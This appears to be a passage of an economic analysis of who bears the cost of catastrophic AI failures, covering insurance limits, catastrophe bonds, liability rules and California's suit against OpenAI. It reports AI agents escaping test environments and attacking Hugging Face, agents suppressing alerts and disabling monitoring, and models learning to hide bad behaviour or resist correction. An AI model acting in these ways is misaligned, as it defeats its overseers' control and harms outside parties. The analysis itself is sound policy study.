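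Less is public about Anthropic's insurance. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training on pirated books, and Criddle and Harris reported that it was paying partly with its own money. Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus later disclosed that insurance had not paid the full amount. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) says it is unclear how much the company paid directly.

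OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own and fund. A captive sets money aside for claims, but the money still comes from the company's own investors. If a large claim emptied the captive, the parent company would have to pay the rest.

Anthropic now hardly needs insurance against a contained incident. It has about $249 billion after its share sales, enough to pay the authors' settlement more than 160 times. A $300 million policy would add about 0.1% to what it could spend on damages. Cover would have to reach tens of billions of dollars to make much difference to shareholders.

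Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's (2026) *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. According to Nolan, the prospectus also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers might lack the expertise too. More capital would not fix that, because an insurer that can't judge the risk doesn't know what to charge.

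People in the insurance business agree with this warning, which alone would be weak evidence because companies warn investors about almost everything. Trout and colleagues expect that private insurers could just about cover AI catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, and call anything much larger "all but uninsurable". They want governments to take on the largest losses, which gives them some reason to stress the industry's limits. Even so, an analyst estimating Anthropic's value after a serious failure should assume insurance will pay for very little of the damage.

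### Why the market is so thin

CSIS judges whether private insurers can cover a risk by applying nine tests that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, had found that generative AI fails three of them outright. In CSIS's detailed discussion, these are the largest possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's knowledge of its customer, but its summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The average means little when losses range from the C$812 that an invented refund policy cost Air Canada to the $1.5 billion that the authors' lawsuit cost Anthropic.

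CSIS considers insurers' lack of information about their customers the most basic problem. A customer knows which models it runs and how closely they are monitored, but the insurer mostly has to rely on what the customer tells it. Reckless businesses are then the most eager to buy cover, and careful ones may become less careful once they have it. If insurers can't tell reckless customers from careful ones, they raise prices for everyone or stop offering cover.

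Its cheapest recommendation is a federal database of AI incidents. Companies would report minor failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots do, and the law would require them to report severe ones. This would help insurers estimate how often contained incidents happen. The database could also collect reports of near misses, such as agents that escape a test environment without doing damage, but it can't supply a record of irreversible losses.

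CSIS also wants state insurance regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, and to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each line of insurance covers AI. More businesses would then discover they have no AI cover, which might create demand for policies that include it. For the largest losses, CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop but delay it until there are data to design it with.

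CSIS also recommends licensing independent organisations to inspect AI systems against agreed standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS study. A bipartisan draft bill would require large frontier developers to hire such an inspector within a year and again every six months. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that inspectors would need a public licence and, under the state bills, could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but an inspector would still want the developer to hire it again six months later.

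### Whether insurers make their customers safer

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and Trout and colleagues give several examples of insurers doing so. Property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Between 1926 and 1945, while insurers' engineers were inspecting factories, injury rates fell by half. US car insurers set up a crash-testing institute, and road deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Better roads, medicine and laws also saved lives, so these figures don't measure how much the insurers achieved.

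The evidence from anaesthesia is clearer. Researchers pooled insurers' malpractice claims and used them to develop safer procedures. This helped reduce deaths sharply, and premiums fell too.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison with AI, and its record is poor. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Insurers may even have helped finance attackers by reimbursing ransom payments. CSIS accepts this finding and explains that insurers had no way to check a customer's security. The market took about 20 years to mature, and by then insurers could charge for the risk but had done little to reduce it.

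An insurer of a frontier developer would be in much the same position as those cyber insurers. It could not spot hazards as easily as a factory inspector spots an unguarded machine. Car insurers can learn from thousands of crashes, but AI changes too fast for old claims to be much of a guide. Tracey-Lee Kus of Aon, quoted by Insurance Times (2026), said that even in cyber insurance, past frequencies no longer predict future losses well enough. Trout and colleagues propose testing AI systems directly and basing premiums on the results. That could work for faults that tests detect, but Anthropic has warned investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline.

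Small policies also give insurers little reason to spend money on prevention. Suppose an insurer has sold a developer $300 million of cover and puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1%. If its inspectors halve that chance, the insurer saves $1.5 million a year on average, which would not pay for many frontier-model experts. It also saves nothing by stopping a $300 million accident from becoming a $300 billion one, because it pays $300 million either way.

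Trout and colleagues concede that no institution can insure against extinction, but think that insuring smaller, related risks may help to control the risk of extinction. This is plausible when the same weakness causes both small and large losses. If a badly sealed test environment leads to small escapes, an insurer that demands better sealing also makes a large escape less likely. The argument is less plausible for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, because the insurer would have no small claims to learn from.

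### Compulsory cover

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends a narrower rule for the United States. It would require insurance for certain uses of AI and, for some kinds of damage, impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless.

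Limited liability gives a company's owners a reason to buy too little insurance, and making insurance compulsory would address that. But it would not make insurers willing to sell more. If Congress required each developer to carry $10 billion of cover and insurers offered $500 million, developers would have to stop work or Congress would have to lower the requirement. With the amounts on offer today, compulsory insurance could pay for contained incidents and a small part of a serious failure.

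### An industry pool with the government behind it

Congress faced a similar shortage when private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute afterwards. The insurance and contributions now provide roughly $16 billion in total. The act caps the operators' liability at that amount, and Congress has promised to decide what to do about any further damage.

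Trout and colleagues outline a version of this scheme for AI. As CSIS describes it, private insurance would cover about the first $500 million, and an industry-funded pool would cover losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars. The government would backstop both.

Nearly a hundred reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, but only about five American companies might share the cost of an AI disaster. A $20 billion claim would then cost each of them $4 billion. Anthropic could afford that today. But if the disaster led governments to halt every frontier model, all five companies would lose their revenue just when they had to pay.

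CSIS also notes that reactors are at known sites and an accident at one is easy to recognise, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and someone would have to certify that they all belonged to one event. Lawyers can argue about such questions for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack until they settled in January 2024.

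A pool in which developers must help pay for one another's accidents could improve safety in a way that ordinary insurance might not, because each developer would want to know how carefully the others worked. But developers would have to open their research to competitors or a trusted inspector, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest they would resist.

A government backstop could cover losses well above $100 billion from serious failures, because a government can borrow and tax after a disaster and so doesn't need a reserve beforehand. In the opening example, a backstop would remove the $8 billion and leave a charge close to the expected loss of $100 million. The risk would pass to taxpayers, who might never be paid for bearing it. Trout and colleagues warn that the US backstop for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness, according to CSIS. No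 pool could cover an irreversible loss of control, since there might be no government left to pay claims or nobody left to make them.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also provide the cover. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a high yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it.

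Reti and Weil assume that the bonds would have an expected loss of 2% a year and that developers would pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. Investors would demand much more than the expected loss because the risk is new and because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their shares at the same time. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would cover between about $350 million and $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even then, the bonds would cover at most 5% of a $100 billion accident, so they could pay only for contained incidents and the cheapest serious failures.

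The price of such a bond might be more useful than the cover, because it would show what investors charge to bear a specific AI risk. It would not reveal the probability of a loss, because a payment of 12% a year could mean an expected loss of 2% plus an extra charge of five times that, or an expected loss of 4% plus an extra charge of twice that. Comparing two developers' bonds with identical terms would be more informative, since investors would probably want a similar extra charge on both. Reti and Weil also propose charging developers more if they have worse safety scores, using an index that nobody has built yet. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he would have an interest in that market.

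How well the contract works depends on how it defines a catastrophe. If it paid only after a court awarded damages, the payout would be accurate but slow. It could pay sooner if the trigger were an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of money or computing power, but that trigger might fail if the system held those resources through a person it had deceived. One reader of the article objected that in the disasters people fear most, "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry".

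The objection is decisive for an irreversible loss of control, because a low price for insurance against it would not be evidence that the risk was small. An investor who was sure that AI would kill everyone within ten years could still sell that insurance by buying a catastrophe bond. She would collect 12% a year until then, and the money she lost at the end would have been useless to her anyway.

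## Who bears the loss, and what that does to spending on alignment

If a developer's AI system did $15 trillion of harm, insurers and bond investors would pay for almost none of it. The developer's shareholders would lose their investment, and the victims would bear most of the remaining loss. In a 1986 article, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell showed that a company has less reason to be careful when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. He called this the judgment-proof problem, after the legal term for a defendant who can't pay what a court orders.

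### The judgment-proof problem

A company that cares only about money chooses its yearly safety spending, s, to make this total as small as possible:

s + p(s) · min(L, W)

Here p(s) is the yearly chance of an accident at that level of spending, L is the harm the accident would do, and W is what the company is worth. The owners would lose min(L, W), the smaller of the two, because limited liability caps their loss at W.

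Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $15 trillion of harm, and could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $20 billion a year. The spending would save society 0.5% of $15 trillion, or $75 billion a year in expected harm. But the company can't lose more than the $1.5 trillion it is worth, so it would save only 0.5% of that, or $7.5 billion, and would choose not to spend the $20 billion. It would make the same choice if the harm were $150 trillion. The company would have to be worth at least $4 trillion for the spending to be in its interest.

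In this example, the company would lose money even by spending a smaller amount. If every $20 billion halves the chance, and smaller sums reduce it at the same proportional rate, the first dollar saves society about $5.20 and the company about 52 cents. The best amount for society would be about $48 billion a year, which would bring the chance down to about 0.19%, but the company would still do best to spend nothing.

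Nobody knows what p(s) looks like for a real developer, and money may not be the main constraint. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, a company would have to give up years of growth as well as money, so its owners would have even less reason to make the risk that small.

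Shareholders who own many companies can lose more than W. Suppose the same accident also took $5 trillion off the value of other listed companies. Investors who owned the whole market would save 0.5% of $6.5 trillion, or $32.5 billion, so they would want the developer to spend the $20 billion. Large index funds are in roughly this position, but they can't make Anthropic spend the money, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can outvote them.

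The people who run a developer would also suffer in a catastrophe, and they may care about everyone else who would. Shavell's formula leaves out both considerations, which could matter a great deal. But Growiec and Prettner suspect that the few people deciding whether to deploy transformative AI are unusually willing to run existential risks, or feel that competition forces them to. They point out that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all given high estimates of the chance of doom while continuing to build AI.

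### What customers pay for

Developers have commercial reasons to keep control of their systems, apart from the risk of lawsuits. Companies pay for agents they can trust with their files, and many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. A high valuation also gives a developer more to lose. Halving its risk would save the company in the example $7.5 billion a year at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but only $250 million a year at $50 billion.

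But customers can reward only the safety they can see. Suppose a developer has $1 billion a year to spend on one of two projects. The first would cut visible mishaps, such as deleted databases, from 20 a year to 10. Each mishap costs the developer $200 million in lost sales and does $50 million of harm to outsiders. The second would cut the yearly chance of the $15 trillion accident from 0.1% to 0.05%.

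| Project | Saved by the developer each year | Harm to outsiders avoided each year |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the visible mishaps | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Halve the chance of the large accident | $0.75 billion | $7.5 billion |

The developer chooses the first project, although the second would prevent 15 times as much harm to other people. The first would also be easier for managers to defend, since they could show the board that the number of mishaps had fallen. If the second project worked perfectly, the company would probably look the same as if it had never paid for it.

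The two projects overlap when the same weakness causes both kinds of failure, but they can also conflict. A developer under pressure to reduce visible mishaps may train a model until the bad behaviour stops appearing in tests. This could teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of removing its cause, and customers would see the same improvement either way.

Customers can see least into the developer's own research environment. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI put safeguards into the models it released but deliberately left them out or removed them during training and experiments. There can be good reasons for this, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But the testing environment then has to contain the model, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI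 missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face reported it.

Monitoring may become less reliable too. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A customer who used ChatGPT to write reports would have had no reason to notice either problem.

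### What competition does

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures, which had already delayed one training run, might also affect its revenue growth, EconoTimes reports. Under the earlier formula, V = C/(r + h − g), a measure that permanently lowers growth, g, by 0.1 points raises the company's value only if it lowers the hazard rate, h, by more than 0.1 points. If r + h exceeds g by 4 points, losing that much growth would by itself take about $37 billion off a $1.5 trillion company. In a $15 trillion accident, people other than the shareholders would bear nine-tenths of the loss, so they would want the company to give up more growth for the same reduction in the hazard rate.

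Competition makes the exchange worse for shareholders as well. A developer alone in its market could delay a model and sell it later to the same customers, but one with rivals a few months behind would lose some of them. The economist Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that competition had made American bank licences less valuable, and that banks took more risks because they had less to lose. AI developers could also take more risks if competition pushed down their profits and valuations.

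A rival's accident could also ruin a careful developer. Suppose five developers, each worth $1.5 trillion, each run a 0.2% yearly chance of an accident that would destroy all five, and each could halve its own chance by spending $5 billion a year. A developer that acts alone cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.9%, which reduces its own expected loss by only $1.5 billion a year, so the spending isn't worth it. If all five act, the total risk falls to 0.5%, and each reduces its expected loss by $7.5 billion a year, for a net gain of $2.5 billion. All five would benefit from an agreement to spend the money, but each would gain more if the other four paid and it did not.

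Dario Amodei's answer to this problem is a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company presses the others to match it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

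Skilled researchers are scarce and can judge a safety practice better than most customers, so this pressure may well be real, though this is Amodei's account of his own company. He concedes that the method works best for the leading developer, whose lead also speeds up everyone else. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In a later essay, he asks for laws that would hold all developers back, including mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

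A strict enough law that bound all five developers in the example would solve their problem. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, examined a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that leaked in October. He thought it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and wrote that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won out over its safety concerns. Amodei's November proposals came six weeks later and may be stricter, but they are still only an outline.

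### What developers actually spend

Anthropic has recently been more cautious than Shavell's formula would predict for a company that cares only about money. Amodei said on November 30 that in recent months the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, Nolan reports. Amodei announced the training delay the same day. Ortutay says Anthropic will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety.

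These moves took people away from improving the next model, so the loss was greater than their salaries. The spending was still small compared with the example. Even if each of 100 people cost $10 million a year, including the computing they used, the total would be $1 billion, or about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to act. It recruits on its reputation for safety, but several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

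The best-known promise by another developer came from OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that it would give a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to use over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share. By then the team's two leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it. Computing power used for alignment research can't also serve customers or train the next product, and no outsider could enforce the promise.

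OpenAI has spent more on containment since the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company said it was building more isolated testing environments, further restricting internet access and adding monitoring. We would expect this from a company that responds to visible failures. The safeguards may also prevent worse accidents, but OpenAI strengthened them after an outsider noticed the damage.

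Reliable figures for safety's share of any developer's research budget are hard to find. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he did not give the fraction. The figures that Growiec and Prettner cite are old and cover the whole field. One source estimated that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, when companies were spending billions on making AI more capable. It also estimated that about 400 people were working on alignment in 2022. Another source put safety research at 1% to 3% of AI publications. Anthropic's latest transfer of staff alone equals at least a quarter of the 2022 alignment workforce, although some of those people will work on security instead.

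A published share would also be hard to interpret, because a budget labelled "safety" doesn't separate work that pays for itself from work that doesn't. Training a chatbot to follow instructions counts as alignment work, but customers would pay for it anyway. Protecting model weights from theft makes the world safer, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. The judgment-proof problem concerns only the work that doesn't pay for itself.

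### How much society would pay

Growiec and Prettner conclude that society underinvests in alignment on a "colossal" scale. They estimate the fraction of all consumption that a planner acting for humanity would give up every year from now on to remove the risk of extinction. Their main estimates assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year and that the planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year. With a risk aversion (γ) of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

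For γ = 1, their equations reduce to a short formula for this fraction:

1 − e^(−p·(ln C₀ + g/ρ))

Here p is the chance of extinction, g is growth with AI, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of the least a person needs to survive. The published results imply that C₀ is about 47,000. That is far too high on any ordinary view of subsistence, and it makes survival look more valuable. The table shows the fraction recalculated with C₀ = 50, and then with growth of 5% as well. Only the 87.5% comes directly from the paper.

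| Chance of immediate extinction | C₀ = 47,000, growth 30% | C₀ = 50, growth 30% | C₀ = 50, growth 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% | 75% | 43% |
| 1% | 19% | 13% | 5.4% |

Even the smallest of these figures is about 5% of world consumption, or several trillion dollars a year. If spending on catastrophic AI risk had grown a thousandfold since 2020, it would be $50 billion, less than 0.1% of world consumption. So the conclusion that society spends too little doesn't depend on an enormous AI boom or on the odd value of C₀.

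This depends on how much safety the money can buy. The planner is paying to eliminate the risk completely, which no one can guarantee. Growiec and Prettner have no equivalent of p(s), so they can show that safety would be worth trillions but not that another $20 billion of research would deliver much of it. If safety progress were limited by a shortage of good researchers or time, the planner would do better to slow development. With γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner would do that, and would refuse to develop transformative AI unless the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. With γ at 1, the planner would accept a chance of up to 45%.

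### Punitive damages for near misses

The law could try to make developers pay for the part of the harm that W leaves out. Compulsory insurance would cover some of it, up to the amount insurers will sell. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who helped propose catastrophe bonds for AI, has suggested that when courts rule on small accidents, they also charge developers in advance for a large one.

Ordinarily a court makes a careless company pay for the damage it did. Weil would add punitive damages when a small accident shows that the developer risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for or insure. In the worked example, the $15 trillion harm exceeds the company's value by $13.5 trillion. At a 1% chance per year, the expected loss that the company doesn't pay for is $135 billion a year. If the same weakness causes ten small accidents a year, a court could add $13.5 billion to the damages for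 each.

The company would then want to spend the $20 billion, because halving both the large risk and the number of small accidents would save it $67.5 billion in punitive damages and $7.5 billion of its own expected loss. The total, $75 billion, equals what society would save.

No developer could pay $135 billion a year today, but if the risk were really that high, the business would not be worth running. At a yearly chance of 0.01%, the damages would average $1.35 billion a year. At the multiple of 25 used earlier, that would lower the company's valuation by about $34 billion, and analysts would have a cost to put in their forecasts.

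The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil means. The intruders reached five customer datasets, a small loss compared with what several hundred coordinated agents might have done to a hospital network. But a court would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that has never happened, and two juries could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. Punitive damages of $13.5 billion on a $10 million loss would be 1,350 times the compensation. Congress can't simply repeal that limit, because it comes from the Constitution.

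Large penalties for small accidents would also give developers a strong reason to hide the accidents. And if a system behaved well until it was too powerful to correct, courts, like insurers, would have no small accidents to act on.

### The liability bills

Members of Congress have proposed simpler rules. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer. Another bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would help outsiders take developers to court (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability, which they argue would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

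Rules like these could put a price on contained incidents. If a developer lost control of agents 80 times a year and owed $5 million each time, it would pay $400 million a year, and better containment would start to pay for itself. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues more generally that strict (no-fault) liability would shift the risk from society to the companies that expect to profit.

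Strict liability doesn't change the formula for accidents larger than W, because the company still can't lose more than it is worth. Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which only a careless company pays, can work better in such cases. Suppose the measure that halves the 1% risk costs $12 billion instead of $20 billion. Under strict liability, the company wouldn't adopt it, because doing so would reduce its expected liability by only $7.5 billion. Under negligence, the company would adopt it if courts would then consider the company careful, because that would remove the whole expected liability of $15 billion.

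That advantage depends on courts knowing what a careful developer would do. They have little evidence of this, since the systems change every few months and developers keep much of their safety research secret. A victim would also have to prove carelessness with evidence that mostly belongs to the defendant. Strict liability avoids both difficulties, so it probably suits small and medium-sized accidents better.

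Criminal liability isn't limited by W, because an executive's fear of prison doesn't depend on how much the company is worth. It could therefore help deter risks that damages can't, if prosecutors could show that someone had knowingly taken them. It could also make executives reluctant to ask for a risk assessment that prosecutors might later use to convict them.

An American law might not help victims in other countries. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for European rules after the recent incidents with agents. One question in that debate is who should be responsible for harm a model causes during testing, before it is sold.

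### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to hold OpenAI responsible under existing laws. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation over the attack on Hugging Face. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Shavell makes a similar complaint about companies that leave their victims with the loss.

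OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its models, which supports the first claim. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The fines could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI lost control of agents in testing as one violation, the fines would total about $400,000. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers about its safety practices. If the court counted 1.5 million misled customers as one violation each, the fines would reach $7.5 billion, the amount the company in the worked example would save by halving its risk.

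Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, though it may be hard to show that experiments on unreleased models earned any. The fines and forfeited profits would punish past conduct, and would affect future spending only if OpenAI and its rivals expected more suits like this one.

The suit has already revealed information that investors lacked. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. An estimate of how often contained incidents happen, based on the public record, would have been too low by a factor of about three. Bonta says OpenAI is still withholding details of the incidents it knows about, and the court could order it to hand them over.

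The court could change OpenAI's spending most directly by ordering it to alter how it tests and monitors its models. OpenAI would have to obey whether or not the work was worth the money to its shareholders, so the decision would no longer depend on W. A judge would need expert help to write such an order and keep it current as the models changed. The order would bind only OpenAI, so any delay it caused would give Anthropic, Google and xAI time to win OpenAI's customers.
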